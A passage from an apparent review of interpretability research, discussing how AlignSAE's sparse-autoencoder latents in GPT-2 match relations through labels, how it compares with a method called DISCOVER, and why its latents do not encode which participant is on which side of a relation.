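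The one-to-one match between latents and relations comes from the labels. It fell to chance without the part of the loss that uses labels to assign relations to latents, so Yang and colleagues describe it as a product of training that may not reflect how GPT-2 organises relations. DISCOVER also uses labels, but its success on withheld pairs can't come from the labels alone. Withheld pairs are a harder test than new wording for a familiar relation.

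AlignSAE's latents also represent the relation without its participants. A latent for "treated" would be equally active for "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor". The method does better when the order of two relations matters, as in "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 to name the mentor first and then the mentor's classmate, and at each step the correct relation's latent was the most active. If the question asked for the mentor of Barbara's classmate, the same two latents should be active in the opposite order. But this order would come from the tokens at which the latents are active, since neither latent represents which person is on which side of the relation.
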